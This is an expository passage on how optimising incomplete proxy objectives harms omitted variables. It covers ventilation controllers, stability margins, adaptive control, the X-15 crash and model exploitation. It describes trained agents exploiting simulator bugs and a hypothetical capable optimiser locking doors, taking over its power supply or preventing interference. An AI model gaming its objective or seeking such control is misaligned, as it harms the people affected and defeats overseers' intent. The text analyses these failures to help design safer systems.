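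Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harmful case with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting value whichever pair of features the proxy contained. If no feature can go below zero and the proxy is a plain sum, maximising the proxy gives revenue and engagement quality about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a true utility of about 14.1. The best allocation gives each feature 5, for a total of 20.

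### When reaching the floor does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a general condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy guarantees a bad outcome. Ignoring the lower bounds, the set of states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and have a true utility of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$. Here, compact means closed and bounded, so going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than $u$. The condition holds if and only if, for any level of true utility, however low, the lower bounds can be set low enough that full optimisation of the proxy ends at or below that level.

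The argument uses the same swap. A compact set contains a state with the highest proxy score in the set. From there, the optimiser can slightly lower an unmentioned feature that is above its floor and raise a mentioned one. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so it lies outside the set and its true utility is below $u$. An optimiser that keeps raising the proxy therefore eventually leaves the set of acceptable states.

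Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong as an account of when proxies fail. His main example has two features, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can go below zero. The feasible states satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, true utility is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, with a true utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy instead sets $y$ to zero and $x$ to about 4.25, so true utility ends at about 4.25 wherever the process began. That is a fall from 6 if it began at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it began at (2, 2).

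Compactness holds for both starting points, so it cannot distinguish them. The condition is too weak because it guarantees harm only when the floor is low enough. Here, the floor at zero stops the process before true utility drops below 4.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If no state can be worse than some value, then every state is at least that good, and the set in the condition becomes the whole region where $C(s) \le 0$. That region extends downwards without end once the lower bounds are ignored, so it is not compact. Neth replaces $x + y$ with $1/(1 + e^{-(x+y)})$, which ranks all the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The proxy still leads to the same poor state, but compactness fails, which shows that having a lower limit has little to do with the actual problem.

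The end points also leave out much of what happens between them. For example, the optimiser may first use up the unused part of the budget and only then start reducing $y$ to increase $x$.

| Starting point | True utility at the start | Highest value on the way | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), the system raises $x$ to 4 without changing $y$, which is pure gain. It then gives up the remaining 2 units of $y$ to raise $x$ by another 0.25. Someone who compared only the first and last states would report a small success, although the second step had lost most of the benefit of the first.

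Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. One, Minimal Balance, holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. By the theorem, unmentioned features end at their floors, so if Minimal Balance holds, the proxy's optimum is not the best state available. Minimal Balance holds in the example from any starting point, because the best state has $y$ at 3.32, above its floor.

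Actual Balance holds when some unmentioned feature is above its floor now and dropping it to the floor would make things worse than they are now, whatever happened to the other features. If the condition holds, optimising the proxy to the end leaves things worse than doing nothing would. It holds at (3, 3), where the current state is worth 6 and no state with $y$ at zero is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2) because the current state there is worth only 4.

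Actual Balance seems much more useful in practice than the other condition. People can apply it without writing down the true utility function, because it relies only on which states are better than others. A building manager can say whether any saving on the heating bill would make up for air at 5,400 ppm all winter. For an office of twenty people the answer is surely no, so full optimisation will leave the office worse off than it is now. For a storeroom that somebody visits twice a day, the manager might reasonably say yes.

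Neth also measures the loss in two ways. The first is the gap between the best state and the proxy's optimum, which is 2.40 in his example. Designers can compare this with the cost of finding and pursuing the true objective, for instance by buying a carbon dioxide sensor. The second is the gap between the present state and the proxy's optimum, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Both measures assume that the optimiser reaches the proxy's optimum. As Neth says, none of the results show how soon the harm begins, which depends on the optimiser's route.

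### Variables that the objective does mention

The theorem about floors covers proxies that leave a feature out altogether. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that include every feature and increase with each of them, but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that any state where no feature can improve without another getting worse is the optimum of some such proxy. In their example, a system runs a restaurant using a proxy that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it can end up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all. They do not address how often designers or training procedures will produce such a proxy.

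For the office, we can calculate how much an error in the trade-off matters. Suppose the designers add a penalty of $\lambda$ watts for each ppm of carbon dioxide above the outdoor level. The controller then minimises $24q + 100{,}000\,\lambda / q$, with $q$ in litres per second, and the best flow is proportional to the square root of $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to about 9.6 gives 200 L/s. If $\lambda$ is ten times too small, the flow drops to 63 L/s and carbon dioxide settles about 1,600 ppm above the outdoor level. The flow falls to 20 L/s only if $\lambda$ is a hundred times too small. Even a rough weight prevents the worst result in this case, because the total penalty climbs steeply as the damper closes. A penalty that flattened out at high levels would give less protection.

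### Objectives that ask for an ordinary value

Russell's statement is less convincing when the objective is to reach an ordinary value rather than the highest or lowest possible one. A controller made to heat the office as much as possible would run every heater at full power and seal every gap, but thermostats routinely hold rooms at 21 °C with ordinary settings. If those settings already earn a perfect score, the controller gains nothing by pushing an omitted variable further.

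This argument works in a world that stays still. In a real office, people open doors, the sun comes out and the wind changes, so the temperature varies around its average. Suppose the objective is to minimise the expected squared difference between the temperature $T$ and 21 °C. This splits into two parts:

$E[(T - 21)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(T) + (E[T] - 21)^2$.

The controller can bring the second part to zero with ordinary settings. The variance of the temperature remains, and the objective favours making it as small as possible, which is again an extreme value. Outdoor air makes the indoor temperature vary with the weather, so the objective favours a nearly closed damper even if energy is free. A system that also controlled the door locks could reduce the variance further by keeping people from coming and going. A much more capable one might build up spare equipment, take control of its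 power supply or stop anyone from interfering with it.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues reward their controller this way, penalising the squared difference from 22 °C, but a separate rule protects the air supply.

How much this matters depends on how heavily the objective penalises the effort. Reducing the typical deviation from 1 degree to 0.1 improves the score by 0.99, and eliminating it adds only another 0.01. If reducing the variance takes energy and the objective penalises energy use, the optimiser will stop early. If the objective doesn't penalise the method, such as locking doors, even a gain of 0.01 is enough to justify it. A target range also helps, because small fluctuations no longer matter when every temperature between 20 and 22 °C scores the same. Reducing the variance still improves the score, though, as long as the temperature might leave the range.

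### Four questions for each item in the inventory

Designers can now ask of each variable in the inventory whether it is coupled to the objective, whether it competes for a resource, what bounds it and how far the optimisation will run.

A variable is coupled to the objective if some setting changes both the variable and the score. Designers can check for this by tracing each setting's effects beyond the model. Coupling can appear after installation, for example when new windows leave the damper controlling nearly all the fresh air.

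The push is harmful when the omitted variable competes with the objective for a resource. Closing the damper saves heat but worsens air quality. It also keeps out pollen, which helps staff with hay fever. Air quality and pollen are both missing from the objective, and both may reach an extreme, but only the change in air quality is harmful. The resource need not be energy. It could be money, time, floor space or attention, and in the case of the damper motor it is the motor's working life.

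| Item | Coupled to the objective? | Does making it worse free a resource? | What bounds it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Yes, through the damper | Yes, heating energy | Leaks and the damper's smallest opening | As high as the leaks allow in cold weather |
| Wear on the damper motor | Yes, each adjustment can save a little energy | Yes, the savings use up the motor's life | The motor's top speed, then failure | Constant small adjustments |
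| Moisture that causes mould | Yes, through the damper | Yes, heating energy | Leaks and condensation on cold surfaces | Damp walls after several winters |
| Pollen | Yes, through the damper | No, it falls as energy use falls | Zero | Less pollen |
| Daylight | No | No | The windows | No change |

Some bounds are physical, and others come from the range of settings that designers allow. Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, trained building controllers on a reward that combined energy use with thermal comfort and had no term for air quality. The controllers could set ventilation only between 0.3 and 0.5 on the model's scale. The standard setting was 0.3, so they could not reduce the air supply below the standard level.

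Designers can also bound the omitted variable itself. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, notes that a trained controller "maximises the reward exactly as written". It describes removing a requirement from the reward and enforcing it separately, and cites the rule used by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues as an example. That rule calculates the fresh air needed to keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 ppm and overrides the controller whenever it would supply less. For the office, the same formula gives 0.1 L/s divided by 600 ppm, or about 167 L/s of fresh air, which takes 4.0 kW to heat.

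An optimiser that minimises energy will then stay at 167 L/s throughout the cold weather, so the level will sit at 1,000 ppm instead of varying below it. Designers should therefore choose a limit that people could live with permanently. The calculated level can also be wrong, because Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues take the number of occupants from a predetermined profile. If thirty people came to an office whose profile listed twenty, the level would climb towards 1,300 ppm without triggering the rule.

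How far optimisation pushes an omitted variable depends on the range of settings, the time available and the strength of the search. A simple controller with three damper positions, the smallest of which lets in 100 L/s, cannot raise carbon dioxide by 5,000 ppm with twenty people in the room. Replacing it with a better optimiser that can choose any position removes this accidental protection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar argument about far more powerful systems. It gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective, scored only on outcomes, causes a catastrophe. For example, a program that maintains an energy grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted if it acted at random, let alone do serious damage. Under the same conditions,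 limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

True utility does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which is always wrong by the same amount ranks every option correctly, so more optimisation does no harm. Where there is a turning point, designers can stop early or change the proxy, but only if they can tell they are approaching it.

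The rate at which an omitted variable changes under today's settings is a poor guide to where optimisation will push it. At 200 L/s, carbon dioxide rises by about 100 ppm for each kilowatt saved, and at 20 L/s the rate is a hundred times higher. It is safer to run the optimiser on the model, then calculate every coupled variable on the inventory at the settings it returns. Each variable needs a separate calculation because the model omits it, but for carbon dioxide this is a single division.

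## Testing a feedback controller against dynamics its model lacks

Designers can calculate the office's carbon dioxide from the damper setting because the air eventually settles, but some controlled processes never do. Every real process has unmodelled dynamics, which are delays, vibrations or other behaviour that the controller's model lacks. If the controller reacts too strongly, these dynamics can lead to growing oscillations. The stability margin is how far the real process can differ from the model before such oscillations begin.

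### What feedback corrects without a model

Feedback means using measurements of a result to correct the action that produces it, as the ventilation controller does when it measures the room temperature and adjusts the heater. A controller's gain is how strongly it responds to an error, for example how many extra kilowatts of heat it supplies for each degree below target. The controlled system is stable if it returns towards rest after a disturbance instead of moving ever further away.

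Suppose the office loses 0.5 kW for each degree of difference from the outdoor temperature. Somebody wedges open a fire door that the model doesn't include, and another 2 kW escapes. With the heater at a fixed setting, the temperature would fall by 4 degrees. If the controller adds $K$ kilowatts per degree of error, the temperature falls by only $2/(0.5 + K)$ degrees, which is 1 degree for $K = 1.5$ and half a degree for $K = 3.5$. The controller needs no variable for the door because it responds to the door's effect on the temperature.

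Some error remains at any gain, since without an error the controller would not supply the extra heat. Integral action removes this error by keeping a running total of the error over time and adding heat in proportion to that total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the system settles, it settles at exactly 21 °C. This works for any constant disturbance or constant mistake in the model, such as a wrong figure for the walls, as long as the loop is stable and the heater has spare power.

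Integral action can also hide a fault. If the fire door were open all winter, the temperature record would look normal and only the energy bill would reveal the problem. Feedback also can't correct anything the controller doesn't measure, such as carbon dioxide.

The internal model principle, a result from 1970s control theory, extends this to other disturbances. A controller can completely cancel a lasting disturbance, even when the process differs slightly from its model, only if it contains something that generates the same kind of signal. A running total can hold any constant value, so it can cancel a constant disturbance. Cancelling a disturbance that grows at a steady rate requires a running total of the running total. A sine wave of frequency $\omega$ obeys $\ddot d = -\omega^2 d$, and cancelling it requires an oscillator tuned to $\omega$. The outdoor temperature follows a rough sine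 wave over 24 hours, so a controller with only integral action leaves a small daily swing indoors. Designers need to know the form of a disturbance, but not its size or timing. Feedback can reduce a disturbance with no fixed form, such as the draughts from people coming and going, but can't cancel it.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, stated a more general limit in the 1950s, the law of requisite variety. For example, a heater might have three settings and face nine combinations of weather and occupancy, each of which gives a different temperature at any one setting. Any given temperature can arise from at most three combinations, one for each setting, so the nine combinations must produce at least three different temperatures, whatever settings the controller chooses. In general, $D$ disturbances and $R$ responses leave at least $D/R$ outcomes. For the same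 reason, one heater can't hold two rooms at 21 °C when the sun reaches only one of them. A second heater would help, but a better model or another thermometer would not.

### A delay the model lacks

Some processes integrate their input. For example, the water level in a tank rises at a rate set by the inflow. Let $y$ be the deviation from the target level. A controller with gain $k$ changes the inflow by $-ky$, so the model is $\dot y = -ky$. In this model, the deviation decays exponentially, and a higher gain always makes it decay faster.

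Now suppose the correction takes effect only after a delay $T$, so that the real system obeys

$\dot y(t) = -k\,y(t - T)$.

A solution of the form $e^{st}$ must satisfy $s = -k e^{-sT}$. At the edge of stability, the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks, so $s = i\omega$. Matching the real and imaginary parts gives $\omega = k$ and $\omega T = \pi/2$, which means each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The system is therefore stable only if $kT$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57.

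The system is stable for delays up to 1.57 seconds with $k = 1$ per second, but only up to 0.785 seconds with $k = 2$. If the real delay is 0.8 seconds, the first controller brings the tank to its target and the second makes the level oscillate with growing swings. The swings double in size about every 42 seconds, so someone who watched the tank for ten seconds might take them for a harmless ripple. The same calculation applies to the delay in the ventilation inventory. Over short periods a room behaves much like the tank, so if heat takes ten minutes to reach the thermometer, the gain must stay below about 0.157 per minute.

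Optimisation pushes the gain towards this limit. In the model without a delay, the squared deviation adds up to $y_0^2/(2k)$, where $y_0$ is the initial deviation, so doubling the gain halves this total. If the objective also includes a penalty $\rho u^2$ for changes $u$ in the inflow, the best gain is $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. With $\rho = 1$ the optimiser chooses $k = 1$, which is safe with a delay of 0.8 seconds. If $\rho$ is reduced to a quarter because pumping is thought to be cheap, it chooses $k = 2$, which is unsafe with the same delay. The stability margin is an omitted variable here, and the optimiser trades it for faster correction just as the ventilation controller trades fresh air for heat.

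### Margins that optimality guarantees, and when they vanish

The tank controller is a small example of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). An LQR controls a linear process with state $x$ and input $u$, and minimises the total of a quadratic penalty on each. The solution is a fixed set of gains that multiply the measured state. If the controller measures the whole state, its optimality guarantees a large stability margin.

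To see why, imagine cutting the loop at the input and sending in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. The complex number $L(i\omega)$ describes how much the wave grows and how far its phase shifts on one trip around the loop, before the controller subtracts it. If $L(i\omega) = -1$, the wave returns exactly as it left and can sustain itself. The distance of $L$ from $-1$ is therefore a natural measure of safety. The course text *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives the margin from an identity due to Rudolf Kalman. For a single input, the identity equates $|1 + L(i\omega)|^2$ with 1 plus a term from the penalty on the state, which cannot be negative. Hence

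$|1 + L(i\omega)| \ge 1$ at every frequency.

The curve that $L$ traces in the complex plane can't enter the circle of radius 1 around $-1$. That circle covers the real axis from $-2$ to 0, so the curve can cross the negative real axis only at $-2$ or to the left of it. Multiplying the gain by any factor above one half, however large, therefore can't move a crossing onto $-1$. The phase can also shift by up to 60 degrees in either direction, because a point on the unit circle that is at least one unit from $-1$ is at least 60 degrees away.

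A phase margin doesn't guarantee tolerance of any particular delay. A delay shifts the phase of fast oscillations more than that of slow ones, and a control penalty that is small relative to the state penalty makes the loop fast. In the two-state example below, with both states measured, raising the state penalty from 1 to a million increases the phase margin from 62 degrees to almost 90 but cuts the tolerable delay from 0.27 seconds to 0.0016.

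Controllers rarely measure every state. The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the process and corrects it with each noisy measurement. Feeding its estimates to an LQR gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal for a linear process with Gaussian noise. In 1978, John Doyle, then at Honeywell, asked what margins this controller guarantees and showed with a two-state counterexample that there are none. His process is

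$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \quad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m u + w,$

and the controller measures only $x_1$, with noise. Here $w$ is a random disturbance and $m$ is the strength of the input, which the model takes to be 1. The objective penalises $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal feedback gain is $f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}$, and the optimal filter gain is $d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the assumed strength of the disturbance. For the whole system to be stable, the last coefficient of its characteristic polynomial must be positive, which requires

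$m < 1 + \dfrac{1}{df}$.

Both gains are above 4, so an input 6.25% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable at any setting. If both gains are 10,000, an excess of one part in a hundred million is enough.

If the controller measures both states, the same feedback gain gives the polynomial $s^2 + (mf - 2)s + 1$. The system is stable for every $m$ above $2/f$, which is always less than one half, as the LQR guarantee requires. The filter causes the difference because it assumes $m = 1$ when predicting the effect of each input. When the real input is stronger, the estimates are wrong, and the controller acts on them with high gain.

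Large values of $q$ and $\sigma$ make the margins in this example worse, although designers often used such values informally to make controllers less sensitive to model errors. The process itself isn't especially hard to control. If the filter's designer assumes an extremely strong disturbance that enters only with the input, the LQG controller nearly recovers the LQR's margins. A PID controller, which responds to the error, its running total and its rate of change, keeps the process stable for any $m$ above about a third when tuned by a standard rule. An LQG controller's optimality under the assumed noise is therefore no evidence that it is robust, and designers have to check each controller's margins separately.

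### Controllers that adjust their own gains

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, so it seems suited to processes its designers don't fully know. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several types were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how much those proofs depended on their assumptions. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the process's relative degree, which determines how far its phase lags at high frequencies, where models of physical systems are least reliable. In effect, they required the lag never to exceed 90 degrees.

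In the main example, the controller's model has one slow mode and the real process also has two fast, heavily damped ones. In transfer function notation, where $s$ stands for differentiation, the process is

$\dfrac{2}{s+1} \times \dfrac{229}{s^2 + 30s + 229}$,

and the model contains only the first factor. The controller adjusts one gain on the command and one on the measured output, to make the process respond like $3/(s+3)$. If the model were complete, the ideal gains would be 1.5 and $-1$. With the fast modes present, the loop remains stable for any fixed feedback gain up to a size of about 17. An ordinary controller with the ideal gains would therefore have a great deal of room.

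The adaptive controller can use up that room by itself. It changes each gain at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by a signal in the loop. If the error is $a\sin(\omega t + \phi)$ and the signal contains $c\sin\omega t$, their product averages $\tfrac12 ac\cos\phi$. Unless that average is zero, the gain keeps moving in one direction. Rohrs and colleagues simulated several cases:

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
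|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | None | No instability |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Output seems to settle, but the feedback gain drifts until the system becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 3.0 | The same slow drift, then instability |

At 16.1 radians per second, the real process lags by 180 degrees, so a correction at that frequency reinforces the error. A disturbance at any other frequency can cause harm through drift. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so a disturbance one tenth the size takes a hundred times as long, and a short test with low-noise sensors could easily miss the drift.

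In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". The published paper limits this conclusion to algorithms implemented as the literature described them, and allows for their use with a "safety net" such as a stable backup controller.

In a commentary the journal printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, attributes the problem to commands that carry too little information. A constant command can determine only one number, but the controller adjusts two gains. In the example, any pair of gains that adds up to 0.5 gives the correct steady output. This includes the ideal pair, 1.5 and $-1$, but also 20.5 and $-20$, which is unstable. A small disturbance can move the gains along this line without changing the steady output. A sinusoidal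 command determines both gains. The fast modes then do no harm if the command's frequency is low enough and its amplitude is large enough to outweigh the high-frequency noise. When the signals are uninformative, Åström recommends adding a test signal or switching off the adaptation, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data."

Rohrs and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. The sine waves that destabilised their controller met the usual standard for an informative signal, so a signal must also carry its information at low frequencies. They also warned that, even with such signals, the controller may tolerate only an extremely small amount of model error. Åström's diagnosis still seems more useful to designers, because it gives them something to monitor.

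*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) divides later repairs into methods that rely on informative commands and methods that modify the rule for changing the gains. It compares the second group to regularisation in machine learning, which discourages extreme parameter values when fitting a model to data.

A simple modification is to cap the gain. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, capped the feedback gain at 16.7 in a version of Rohrs's example with the command gain fixed. With the original destabilising command, the gain took about 1,378 seconds to reach the region near the cap, and all the signals stayed bounded, whereas they became unstable without the cap. The theorem covers any bounded command, but only for unmodelled dynamics that a fixed gain at the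 cap would leave stable. Hussain and colleagues could set the cap so close to 17 because they had the equations of the unmodelled part. Designers without those equations should set it much lower, which has little downside when the ideal gain is around 1. Bounded behaviour can still be poor. With a constant command of 10, the simulated system ended in a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither grows nor dies away.

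### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. On 15 November 1967, the third aircraft broke up during descent, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call it the only flight accident to kill the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

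Only the third X-15 carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Honeywell. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) explains how it worked. The MH-96 monitored its output for oscillations at around 0.5 Hz, the frequency at which its designers expected instability. It lowered the gain if these oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain as high as stability seemed to allow, so the aircraft handled consistently from dense air to almost none. Pilots generally rated it as good as or better than the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry.

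According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experimental probe began arcing one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spin and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, which Barshi and colleagues attribute to the structural loads from this oscillation. They also report that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain.

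A control surface that has reached its maximum rate falls behind its commands, like the delayed correction in the tank. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) shows how this lag can make an adaptive law fail. In a simulated aircraft, the control system became unstable when the law ignored the actuators' limits. The paper proposes separating out the error caused by these limits so that the controller doesn't change its gains in response to it.

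Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its planned path, spun and entered a limit cycle. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that includes integral action and allows for the actuator limits. The simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault, and they concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller.

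That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They chose the fault with hindsight, assumed the 80% loss, and reconstructed the order of events from the radio transcript. The new controller uses measurements of the aircraft's angles to the airflow, but during Adams's flight warning lights came on for the computer and instruments that supplied such data. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), working from reconstructed flight data in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, blame a combination of electrical, instrument and control failures and oversights in the design of the pilot's displays. They add that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction, and that Adams probably could have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control.

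The X-15 accident still shows the danger of using the onset of oscillation as a guide to the highest safe gain. The method deliberately keeps the stability margin small, so a fault can remove it before the controller can respond. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive system for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15, so NASA did not take the accident as a reason to abandon adaptation.

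### The small-gain test

Designers can check a fixed controller without an exact model of the dynamics they left out, as long as they can bound the model's error at each frequency. They treat the controlled model and the model's error as two blocks connected in a loop. The gain of a block is the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. By the small-gain theorem, if both blocks are stable and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop is stable, because every signal shrinks on each trip around it.

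1. Confirm that the controller makes the model itself stable. With $L$ as before, calculate $M(i\omega) = L/(1 + L)$, the response of the controlled model's output to its target.
2. Measure the real process with steps or sine waves across the range of frequencies. At each one, set a limit $e(\omega)$ on the difference between the process and the model, as a fraction of the model's response. Include the longest credible delay, and leave a generous allowance at frequencies too high to measure.
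3. Check that $|M(i\omega)| \times e(\omega)$ is below 1 at every frequency.
4. If it isn't, reduce the gain or measure the process more accurately where the test fails, and repeat.

The theorem needs the error block to be stable, so the model must already include any unstable behaviour of the process.

For the tank, $|M| = k/\sqrt{\omega^2 + k^2}$, and a delay of $T$ produces a relative error of at most $\omega T$. Their product is always below $kT$, so the controller passes if $kT$ is no more than 1. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, a gain of $k = 1$ passes, but a gain of 1.5 gives $kT = 1.2$ and fails, although the system is stable. Replacing the bound $\omega T$ with the exact error, $2|\sin(\omega T/2)|$, raises the largest passing value of $kT$ to about 1.47, close to the true stability limit of 1.57. A pass proves stability for every error within the bound used, but a failure may only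 mean that the bound was too cautious.

In Rohrs's example, a fixed controller with the ideal feedback gain passes easily. The product peaks at about 0.21, at around 6 radians per second, so the error could be nearly five times as large before the test failed. The adaptive controller can't pass the test. Rohrs and colleagues proved that its adjustment mechanism has infinite gain, since a small persistent error can move the controller's gains without limit. No product that includes the mechanism can be below 1, however accurate the model. Failing the test doesn't prove instability here either, but the designer needs another argument for stability, such as a cap with its own proof.

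Passing also says nothing about variables outside the loop. A heater controller can have excellent margins while the damper stays shut.

### Controllers that come from training

A neural network trained to control a process has no general guarantee like the LQR's, and Doyle's counterexample shows why better training doesn't necessarily provide one. On his two-state problem, the LQG controller is the best possible policy. A completely successful learning procedure would find a policy that behaves the same way, so an input 6.25% too strong would destabilise it. A less successful procedure might happen to find a more robust policy. Training on many variants of the process is a form of robust optimisation, since it puts some robustness into the objective. The trained policy still needs its own test, because its margins depend on which variants the designers chose.

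The small-gain theorem applies to nonlinear blocks, so designers can use it with a network if they can put an upper bound on how strongly its output responds to its input. A simple way to get a bound is to multiply the maximum stretch each layer can apply to a signal. Three layers that each stretch it by at most 3 have a combined bound of 27, but the directions in which the layers stretch most seldom line up, so the true figure may be far lower. Many sound controllers will fail the small-gain test with such a loose bound. Designers can instead calculate the network's slope at an operating point and find the ordinary gain and phase margins there. Those margins apply only to small disturbances around that point, so designers of a building controller need to calculate them for a cold morning with empty rooms as well as a mild afternoon with full ones.

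Designers can also measure stability margins directly. In a simulator, they place an adjustable gain and an adjustable delay between the policy and the process, and increase each until the system oscillates. A common rule of thumb for conventional controllers is that the loop should tolerate a doubling of the gain and a phase shift of at least 30 to 45 degrees, and there is little reason to hold a trained policy to a lower standard. The delay it tolerates should be well above the longest delay measured in the real system. Because the policy is nonlinear, the designers should repeat the test with large disturbances, small ones and combinations of them. The runs should also be long, since the tank's oscillation took 42 seconds to double and the capped gain in Rohrs's example drifted for more than 20 minutes. The simulator may lack the dynamics that matter, so the designers must then repeat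 the test cautiously on the real equipment.

These results apply only to the version of the policy that the designers tested. A policy that keeps learning in service is an adaptive controller, so it can drift in the way Rohrs and colleagues described. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace close ties between reinforcement learning and adaptive optimal control back to the early 1990s. It is safer to freeze the policy in service, retrain it separately and measure its margins again before each release. If the policy must learn in service, designers can limit how far its response may change, pause learning when the data carry little information and keep a fixed controller with known margins ready to take over.

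## Checking a policy planned or trained inside a model

A stability margin shows how a policy behaves around its target, but not whether it was the right policy to choose. An optimiser that plans or trains inside a model picks the policy that scores best there, and part of that score may come from the model's errors. Choosing a policy because these errors raise its score is called model exploitation.

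Any policy's score in a model is its true value plus an error, so a search for the highest score tends to select policies with large positive errors. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies are equally good, and the model misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The highest score will on average be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of that error, compared with about 1.5 if there were ten candidates. A wider search therefore makes the winning score less trustworthy, even with the same model.

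Training can also steer a policy step by step towards situations where the model is wrong. Suppose the designers of the office controller replace their heat equations with a model learned from last winter's logs. Staff ran the heater at full power on only a few mornings, all of them sunny, and the logs don't record sunshine. The learned model attributes the sun's warmth to the heater, so it predicts more heat per kilowatt at full power than at half power. An optimiser that minimises energy will then choose short bursts at full power just before work starts, which will leave the rooms cold when staff arrive on cloudy mornings.

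### Three simulators and their repairs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a small controller inside a learned copy of a level from the video game Doom. The player has to avoid fireballs and is scored on how many time steps it survives, up to 2,100. One neural network compressed the game's images, and another learned from recorded random play to predict what would happen next. The controller then trained entirely on those predictions.

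In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear, which is impossible in the real game. The controller could also read the prediction network's internal memory, which made such flaws easier to find. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the "temperature", a setting that makes the predictions more random.

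| Temperature | Average score in the learned copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned copy did no better in the real game than random play, which scores about 210. Raising the temperature added noise to the copy and made the controllers' tricks unreliable, but too much noise lowered the real score again. Scores in the copy fell steadily as the temperature rose, so they could not be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting for the real game.

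Hand-written simulators have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks, ramps and walls. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the agents found bugs in the physics engine. The engine let seekers move without touching the ground, so they rode boxes to the hiders' shelter. Hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall.

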